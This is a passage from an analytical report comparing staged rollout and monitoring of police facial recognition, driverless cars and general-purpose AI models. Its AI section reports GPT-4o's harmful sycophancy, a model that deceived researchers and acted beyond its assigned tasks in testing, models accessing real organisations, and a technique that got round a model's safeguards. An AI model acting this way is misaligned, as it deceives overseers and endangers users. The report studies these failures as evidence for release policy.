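| 50 | 92% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 370 | None |
| 55 | 89% | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 1,200 | None |
| 60 | 87% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 3,000 | None |
| 63 | 83% | None | None | None |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 60 cuts false alerts by about 90 per cent, while the share of watchlisted people recognised falls by only five percentage points. The change seems worthwhile for live use, especially for Black women, who had the highest false alert rate.

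The laboratory judged the software equitable at a threshold of 55 because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. But there were only seven false alerts, involving three people, which is too few to rule out a serious disparity. The published averages imply that five of the seven involved one Black woman, whom the software wrongly flagged on half of her walks. Treating "not significant" as "equitable" also makes a smaller test easier to pass, because it is less able to detect differences.

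The Met uses software from another company, NEC, with a threshold of 0.64 on a different scale, so these thresholds do not apply to it. In 2023 the laboratory found no statistically significant differences between groups for the NEC software at 0.6 or above.

### Why missed matches leave no record

Officers can discover a false alert by checking the person's identity. When the software misses someone on the watchlist, it gives no alert, so officers do not stop the person. The Met's register has no column for missed matches, and the force could not fill one in because it does not know which people on the watchlist walked past the cameras.

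If the Met's software missed 11 per cent of watchlisted people, as Corsight's did at a threshold of 55, it would have missed about 350 matches in 2026 alongside its roughly 2,860 correct alerts. The real number could be higher, because the testers asked volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the cameras, and people avoiding the police might hide their faces.

The railway trial is hard to interpret for the same reason. Perhaps nobody on the watchlist passed through the stations, or perhaps some did and the software failed to recognise them. Police could find out by adding volunteers to the watchlist and sending them past the cameras during ordinary deployments.

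### Searches after a crime

Police also use retrospective facial recognition, which compares an image from CCTV or a phone with stored photographs. In December 2025 the National Physical Laboratory published tests of the software that forces used to search the Police National Database. At a low threshold, searches for people not in the database returned false matches for 0.04 per cent of white people, 4 per cent of Asian people and 5.5 per cent of Black people.

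The Guardian reported that police chiefs raised the threshold in 2024 to reduce the bias, then reversed the decision after forces complained about losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. Some of the lost matches would presumably have been useful, but lowering the threshold again meant giving up a way to reduce the bias.

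The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Home Office has since tested replacement software, which forces can adopt from 2027. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the new software as "without bias".

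A false match in a retrospective search can also lead to an arrest. According to SC Media, Big Brother Watch has cited a man whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. That match may have come from a retrospective search, so the case does not necessarily contradict the Met's statement that none of its false live alerts led to an arrest.

### Publication, outside reporting and stopping

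No law specific to facial recognition sets out what police must publish after a deployment, but the Met lists the place, duration, watchlist size, threshold, faces seen, alerts and outcomes. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) has nearly the same columns. These records give more detail than the national Taser statistics do about individual incidents, and anyone can use them to recalculate the error rates.

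Reporting to outside bodies is weaker. Police must refer a serious Taser injury to an outside body, but not a false alert. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that ICO audits of five forces produced 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. But audits are occasional, and the ICO cannot investigate problems that nobody reports to it.

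No published error threshold would automatically halt live use. The College of Policing suggests that false alerts should affect fewer than one in 1,000 passers-by in most situations. This is a very loose limit for a force as busy as the Met. At that rate, the Met would have had about 4,650 false alerts in 2026, and more than 60 per cent of its alerts would have been wrong.

Essex Police paused its live deployments after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The pause was responsible but voluntary, so another force with the same results could have carried on.

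On 4 November 2026 the government promised a specific law, compulsory independent testing for bias and a new watchdog. In extreme cases, the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology. By 17 November ministers had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill in Parliament. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked who would decide whether a particular use was effective and acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources.

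### The case for and against wider use

The police argue that the technology finds dangerous people whom officers would otherwise miss. In 2026, the High Court rejected a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition. In the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, its commissioner, Mark Rowley, cited more than 2,100 arrests, including those of people wanted for rape and domestic abuse. Neil Basu, formerly the police chiefs' lead on Tasers, also supports the technology, partly because an officer makes the final decision.

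Critics such as Big Brother Watch (2025), responding to the Met's annual report, object that most of the people flagged are not wanted for arrest. In 2026, 52 per cent of alerts ended in arrest and about 36 per cent in no action. A stop without an arrest can still be useful, because watchlists include people police need to check. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, the Met stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested the seven who had breached their conditions. This meant that police also stopped 79 people in public who had apparently complied with theirs.

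The objection to mass scanning would apply even if the system produced no false alerts, because the Met scanned about 3,100 faces for every arrest in 2026. StopWatch argues that police have repeatedly introduced this kind of surveillance before looking for a legal justification. The Bridges case supports that criticism, although the Met's later court victory shows that deployments can be lawful under the existing rules.

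The proposed law would allow live facial recognition only where officers believe that wanted people could be present. This may not restrict the Met much. The force already justifies 280 of its 295 deployments in 2026 as policing crime hotspots. Its watchlist has about 18,000 photographs, so officers could almost always believe that someone on it might walk down a busy London street. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* proposes a stricter system, in which Parliament would list the permitted purposes and police would need independent authorisation.

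## Driverless cars: permits, crash reports and miles driven

In California, a company that wants to run driverless cars needs the state's permission at each stage, and the state can withdraw it, whereas British police forces decide for themselves when to extend facial recognition. The US federal government also requires companies to report crashes. Cars record their own mileage, so it should be easier to calculate a meaningful accident rate for them than for Tasers, but the companies hold most of the data.

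### California's staged permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits in stages. A company must test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy them commercially. Under rules adopted on 28 April 2026, ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage and heavy trucks 500,000 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Robotaxi companies must also meet the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, which the new rules did not change.

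California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* requires the test miles to cover the car's whole "operational design domain", the roads and conditions it is designed for. Applicants also submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the car is safe enough. The DMV then decides whether the car poses an "unreasonable risk". The law firm Covington points out in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that the rules do not define this term, which leaves officials a lot of discretion.

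Meeting the mileage requirement alone proves little about safety. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gives a rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the United States. At that rate, an average driver would have a 90 per cent chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash. If a company's cars also completed that distance without one, the rule of three would exclude only crash rates above 60 per million miles, nearly 30 times the human average. Testing can still expose more frequent problems, such as hard braking or cars that stop and block the road, and applicants have to report these.

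Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, went far beyond the minimum. It drove more than 13 million test miles between 2014 and 2023 and received seven approvals before it could charge passengers for driverless rides, CBT News reported.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* lists seven changes that require new approval for a company with a deployment permit. They include a new area, type of road or car model, and an increase of more than 15 miles per hour in top speed. For ordinary cars, the application requires another 25,000 test miles. The list does not include new versions of the driving software. The Taser 10's software also changed between tests, but a software change matters more in a driverless car because the software makes every driving decision.

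If problems arise, the DMV can reduce the number of cars a company runs, keep them off certain roads, limit their hours or require a human on board, instead of banning the company altogether. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it urgent.

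The department normally gives 30 days' notice of a suspension. It can act immediately for any of these reasons, none of which depends on a crash rate: the cars pose an "imminent hazard", the company has misrepresented safety information, or the cars are subject to an open federal recall of their driving system.

### How Cruise lost its permits

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before it stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

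Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The department learned of it from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video at the first meeting.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that poor internet connections had probably stopped officials from seeing the full video clearly in some meetings. Cruise's staff had chosen to rely on the video instead of pointing out the dragging themselves. The firm criticised their judgement and their "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that they had set out to deceive anyone.

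On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation of safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country. In November it recalled 950 cars to correct their software, and its chief executive resigned.

The following year, Cruise paid a penalty of $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission. It paid another $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports to the agency. It also paid a criminal fine of $500,000 after admitting that it had submitted a false report. In December 2024 General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

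Losing the permits probably cost Cruise far more than the fines did, which gives other companies a strong reason to be candid. But the power to suspend permits was of little use to the DMV until it knew what had happened. If the other agency had not mentioned the dragging, Cruise might have kept its permits longer.

The 2026 rules make the DMV less dependent on a company's account of a crash. Companies must give the DMV their full federal crash reports, and the DMV can demand video and sensor data. However, the compulsory data recorder only has to preserve the 30 seconds before a collision, which would not cover the moments afterwards when Cruise's car dragged the woman. The DMV can ask for later footage too, but it may not know that it needs to.

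### The federal crash reports

The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required crash reports since 2021, but only from the manufacturers, developers and operators named in its order. The order covers driverless systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human watches the road. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

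The current deadlines come from NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

| What happened | Driverless system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an air bag opened, or a vehicle struck a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needed towing, with none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
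| Less serious damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the driverless car hit something | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Another vehicle hit the driverless car and caused minor damage | No report | – |

These rules took effect on 16 June 2025. Before then, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. The last row of the table is also new. Companies used to have to report a crash even when another driver had bumped the driverless car and the damage was less than $1,000, as the law firm Sidley explains in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. A fall in reported crashes after June 2025 could therefore come from the new threshold rather than safer driving.

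The amendment also ended the requirement to file a report in months without a crash. This saves paperwork but makes it harder to tell a month without crashes from a failure to report. California still requires companies with no collisions to say so.

In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged and said it planned to make the order a permanent regulation. It declined to collect reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. After receiving thousands of reports, it had also concluded that those about minor bumps rarely helped its investigations. This is a reasonable use of limited staff, but near misses can reveal a dangerous fault before anyone gets hurt.

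### Why the crash list gives no rate

Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, as the agency acknowledges in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Suppose one company has 60 crashes in 30 million miles and another has six in one million. The federal list would show ten times as many crashes for the first company, even though it had two crashes per million miles and the second had six.

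Companies also differ in how much they know about crashes involving their vehicles or systems. A driverless car usually sends detailed data to its operator, while a manufacturer of driver-assistance systems may not hear about a crash unless the owner reports it. A company with better data can appear to have more crashes just because it detects more of them.

Even the details of known crashes can be missing from the public data. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the description of the crash. In 2025 Tesla withheld the descriptions of crashes involving its robotaxis in Austin, Texas. Waymo published both its descriptions and its mileage. Without a description, it is hard to tell whether a car turned into traffic or another driver hit it at a red light.

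California's new rules require companies with deployment permits to report their mileage quarterly, which should help the DMV calculate those companies' crash rates. The rules will not cover every service marketed as a robotaxi. CBT News reported, for example, that Tesla's service in the San Francisco Bay Area used human drivers with driver-assistance software.

Incident rates can be misleading when the incidents and the miles come from different sources. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* divided incidents from a public database by 23.4 million driverless miles in California and got 1.67 per million miles, compared with a human rate of 2.1. The two rates are hard to compare because the incidents came from several jurisdictions but the miles only from California. The database also included near misses and software faults that nobody would report to the police if a human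 were driving.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage data. If driverless cars have 80 per cent fewer crashes in total but 96 per cent fewer at intersections, intersection crashes will make up a fifth of their former share (0.04 ÷ 0.20). This method can show where driverless cars do relatively well or badly, but not whether they are safer overall, because a car that had twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

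### Waymo compared with human drivers

Several studies by Waymo's employees compare its crash rates with those of human drivers. The largest peer-reviewed one, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash rates by crash type* (2025) by Kusano and colleagues, covers 56.7 million "rider-only" miles, meaning miles driven without a human driver in the car. Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million rider-only miles by December 2025 and 200 million by February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

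The table also includes an earlier study by Kusano's team and one of insurance claims, which Waymo produced with the insurer Swiss Re.

| Miles | Outcome | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Crashes reported to police | 55% |
| 7.1 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 80% |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims for property damage | 88% |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims for bodily injury | 92% |
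| 56.7 million | Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% |
| 56.7 million | Crashes that injured pedestrians | 92% |
| 56.7 million | Crashes that injured cyclists | 82% |
| 56.7 million | Crashes with a suspected serious injury or death | 85% |

A fair comparison with human drivers requires several adjustments, starting with road type. Waymo drove mostly on city streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians per mile than freeways, so the researchers compared it with humans on similar streets in the same areas. National averages include long freeway journeys, so using them would have made Waymo look worse.

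The crashes being compared must also be equally severe. Waymo has to report many minor bumps that a human driver would never report to the police, so counting all of Waymo's crashes but only the police-reported human ones would be unfair to Waymo. Comparing only crashes with an injury or an opened air bag reduces this problem.

NHTSA's researchers estimate that police records omit about 32 per cent of injury crashes and 60 per cent of those with only property damage. By that estimate, 100 recorded injury crashes represent about 147 actual ones (100 ÷ 0.68). Correcting for this favours Waymo, because it raises the crash rate for human drivers. Without the correction, an 80 per cent reduction in injury crashes would still be about 71 per cent, because Waymo's rate would be about 29 per cent of the human rate instead of 20 per cent (20 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 29).

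The insurance study uses liability claims rather than police reports. Waymo's cars had nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with 78 and 26 expected for human drivers. Because there were only two injury claims, the estimated reduction in injury claims has a wide range, from about 72 to 99 per cent, even allowing only for chance. Liability claims are also not a count of all crashes, because people usually claim against a driver they consider at fault.

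Critics object that average drivers are too low a standard, since they include people who are drunk or driving old cars. The insurance study partly addresses this by also comparing Waymo with recent cars that have modern safety features. Waymo still had 86 per cent fewer property damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims. This comparison does not separate out careful, sober drivers, but differences this large are unlikely to come only from better vehicle equipment.

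In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024), Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding of the University of Central Florida found that autonomous vehicles had lower odds of an accident than human-driven ones in most situations, but about five times the odds at dawn or dusk and twice the odds when turning. These results are weak evidence against Waymo in particular, because the data combined several companies' vehicles and did not include the miles they drove in each situation.

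Waymo's own staff wrote the main comparisons and chose the adjustments, but the studies were peer reviewed, and Waymo publishes its crash data and mileage, so other researchers can check much of the work. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* needed no mileage from companies, and its results pointed in the same direction as Waymo's on intersections and single-vehicle crashes. This makes it harder to dismiss the reductions as a product of Waymo's methods.

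The largest remaining gap in the evidence is whether driverless cars reduce deaths. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that they have travelled too few miles to show this. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, which would mean about two deaths in 170.7 million miles. Even if there had been none, the rule of three would exclude only a rate above 1.8 per 100 million miles, so the cars' true rate could still be higher than the human average.

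People have died in crashes involving Waymo cars. In one, in January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The human crash figures include blameless drivers, so a comparison of rates has to count crashes like this one for Waymo too. Waymo's researchers focus on serious injuries, which are common enough to study sooner than deaths. Their results suggest that the cars probably reduce deaths, but do not show by how much.

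### School buses and construction zones

Crash rates leave out dangerous driving that does not cause a crash. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. Drivers must stop for a bus like this because children may be crossing.

Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November and filed a formal recall on 10 December, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The recall covered 3,067 cars, as Wilson reported in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026). This kind of recall is a software update, so the cars do not need to go to a garage.

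On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether Waymo's update had worked. It covers 2,895 cars, almost three-quarters of Waymo's fleet. Coglianese (2026) reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo completed the update. NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents. St-Pierre (2026) reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta had reported six.

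The incidents after November 2025 show that the update did not fully solve the problem, but it may still have helped. If there were ten violations in the three months before the update and 15 in the six months after it, the monthly rate would have fallen from 3.3 to 2.5, even though most of the violations came after the update. The best measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, and Waymo could probably count those encounters from its sensor data.

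Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but citations undercount violations, because someone has to notice the violation and the police have to issue a citation.

California's DMV intervened more forcefully over construction zones, barring Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026 and calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard". Waymo cars had driven into active zones on 18 May, and the company recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis the next month. In November, three more Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Another appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic.

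Waymo replied that the incidents near the Highway 101 construction site had caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also paused freeway driving in the rest of the country. Before the pause, its cars had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after*).

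The DMV's decision is compatible with Waymo's good overall record. The published comparisons mainly covered city streets, so they provide little evidence of how the cars behave around road workers on a freeway. The DMV left Waymo's city service running and will lift the restriction once the company shows it has corrected the problem. Incursions without a collision do not require a federal crash report, so a regulator that relied on those reports alone might have had to wait until a car hit someone.

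## Staged release of general-purpose AI models

California tells driverless car companies how many test miles they must complete before applying for the next permit. Developers of general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, have mostly set their own release stages, though the US government began to intervene in 2026.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue any text a user gave it. At first OpenAI released only the smallest of four versions, without the training data. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) explains that the company wanted time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI released the other versions over nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

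Meanwhile, OpenAI's research partners studied GPT-2's biases and how easily software could detect its text. OpenAI said their findings, or malicious use of the third version, could change its plan to release the largest. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The second version scored 6.07, the third 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI said the small increase from the third version to the largest made it more inclined to release the largest, which it did that November. OpenAI had learned that people could train GPT-2 further for harmful purposes, but *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) reported little evidence that anyone was doing so. That is only partly reassuring, because machine-written text is hard to trace.

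OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest. Anyone could download each version once it was out, and OpenAI could not take it back. In 2022, Stability AI tried to keep more control over its image generator, Stable Diffusion, by first letting people use it only through a hosted service. The model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, leaked 12 days later.

### What each stage can reveal

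The leading American developers now usually keep their most powerful models on servers they control, so they can choose who has access and revoke it later. A release may go through five stages, though many releases skip some.

| Stage | What the developer can learn | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Scores on fixed tests, and faults that staff notice in daily work | What strangers will ask for |
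| Outside testers | Weaknesses that skilled people find when they try to break the safeguards | How often ordinary users will run into them |
| Selected customers | Whether the model does real work, and whether safeguards get in the way | Harm by or to people the developer would not select |
| Limited traffic | How ordinary users react to the new version compared with the old one | Rare or slow harms, and anything the developer does not measure |
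| General release | Rare harms and unexpected uses | Harms that nobody reports |

Even internal use of a model can harm outsiders. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents in which their models accessed real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Once a model reaches the "Critical" capability level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

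Extensive testing before release may not show whether an AI model's safeguards will hold once the public uses it. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, government, private and internal testers spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round the safeguards for a wide range of dangerous tasks. If they spent 3,000 hours, the rule of three would exclude, with 95% confidence, only a discovery rate above one per 1,000 hours. Among 300 million users, one person in 100,000 trying for an hour would also add up to 3,000 hours, though most would be less skilled than the testers. Anthropic expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

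A release to limited traffic can also miss rare harms. If a trial of 100,000 conversations produces no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as three in 100,000. At that rate, a service with 100 million daily conversations would have 3,000 cases a day.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update had a fault common enough to find in a small trial, but OpenAI missed it because none of its release tests measured it.

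OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made a model more sycophantic. During training, OpenAI scores a model's responses using several reward signals, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like being agreed with, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

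The update did well on most of OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of questions. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and launched the update.

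The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained about flattery, and some responses were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT wrote, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that there was a problem with the model, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

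The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation for the update's sycophancy, which was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone may give a thumbs-up to a response that encourages a bad decision and regret the decision a month later. A larger A/B test would have missed the same problem, because it would only have measured the update's popularity more precisely.

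OpenAI overruled its testers and later called the launch "the wrong call". But the testers' concern was vague, and OpenAI has not said how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they felt that way about half of all updates, blocking every update that made them uneasy would be a poor rule. A short delay to find out what was bothering them would have done little harm.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It said that deception, hallucination (made-up information), and problems with reliability or personality could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. Previously, it had used tests of deception and hallucination mostly to track progress. OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy, promised to announce even subtle updates, and planned to let volunteers try some models early. Volunteers should help find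 faults that annoy people, but may be less useful for finding faults that people enjoy.

### Who controlled the gates in 2026

Four decisions in 2026 show how much the control of releases can vary.

| Decision | Who held the gate | What evidence counted | Were the criteria public beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting Claude Mythos Preview, then releasing Fable 5 (April–June) | Anthropic | Whether safeguards could block dangerous outputs | In general terms, without a pass mark |
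| Withdrawing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | US Commerce Department | A reported way round Fable 5's safeguards | No |
| Limiting GPT-5.6 (June–July) | OpenAI, at the government's request | Further testing of the model and its safeguards | No |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | OpenAI | Its own alignment tests | Some kinds of failure, without a pass mark |

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but judged it too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company gave access to large technology companies, a bank, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

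Anthropic also said that before widening access it needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs, in a statement quoted in Willison's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*. It planned to try the safeguards first on a less risky model from its Claude Opus line, which was sensible because a failure there would do less damage. But Anthropic did not say what share of attacks the safeguards would have to stop.

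Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, less than three months after the announcement. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went only to vetted partners, but has much stronger safeguards. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards. The quick release may therefore reflect real progress, commercial pressure or both, but without a pass mark outsiders could not tell how much each mattered.

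The restricted stage has since become more like a permanent tier. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites security teams and life scientists to apply for access through verification programmes, while the public gets the safeguarded Fable 5.2. According to Claw Times, OpenAI has a similar system for cybersecurity, with three levels of access.

OpenAI's decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company's own safety checks can stop a release. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra early that month and planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the new model tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks during internal testing. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the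 model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

This is better than the Taser pilots, where no police force appears to have published a result that would have stopped them. It also fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. But the public does not know how far short the model fell, or whether the models OpenAI had already released would have passed the same tests.

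### Government access before release

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), giving agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing powerful models. A classified test measures a model's hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough for the framework to cover. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. General release may therefore come well after the 30 days. By its own terms, this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

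Ten days later, before the framework was due, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and officials had provided only verbal evidence.

The concern apparently came from a report by Amazon researchers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same demonstration.

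If that is right, the technique gave attackers very little they did not already have. But most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. The government's concern was also reasonable, because only safeguards separated Fable 5 from the restricted Mythos 5, and a small gap in them might have been a sign of larger ones.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, with a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. According to Anthropic, government testers agreed that both the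 old and new safeguards were extremely strong, which makes it harder to see why the withdrawal was necessary.

Meanwhile, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. The limited release began on 26 June with around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved these companies' participation, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that OpenAI had shared their participation with the government. The difference matters because government approval would mean that OpenAI did not choose the early users alone.

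The government had agreed to a broad release by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In it, Adam Conner argues that after the action against Anthropic, no company could treat such a request as truly voluntary. The government reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

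Keeping the hacking test secret may be justified, since a published version could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. This reasoning does not apply to the rest of the framework, such as who makes the decision, how long it can take and how a company can appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the June action as "arbitrary" and "post-hoc". Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

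### Why vetted users' results may not carry over

Results from vetted users, like those from the volunteers who first carried Tasers, may not predict what happens when access widens. Suppose one request in a million from vetted security teams is an attempt to attack someone, compared with one in 10,000 from the public. If the safeguards stop 99 per cent of attempts in both groups, the rate of harmful responses is a hundred times higher for the public, at one in a million requests rather than one in 100 million, even with the same model and safeguards.

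The share of attacks that the safeguards stop is a better guide than harm per request, because it does not depend on how many users are malicious. Testers can estimate this share by attempting attacks themselves, but it may fall after release as attackers learn which techniques work and spread them.

The vetted Mythos users also had a product with fewer safeguards than the public would get. Their experience could show how capable the model was, but not whether Fable 5's filters worked. The British volunteers at least carried the same weapon as later officers. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 was more useful in this respect, because the company wanted to learn whether its safeguards constrained misuse and whether they obstructed legitimate work.

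Some harms almost never arise among vetted users. A company checking its code for flaws is unlikely to ask for affirmations about hunger, so a year of its use would provide almost no evidence about sycophancy. Early users can also report faults at a higher rate, because security experts notice problems that other people would miss. A fall in reports per user after general release would therefore not necessarily mean that the model had improved.

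*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early users. Such a board could bring in a wider range of people, and auditors would have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. But no board could include the full range of later users, since some will have uses that no board has thought of.
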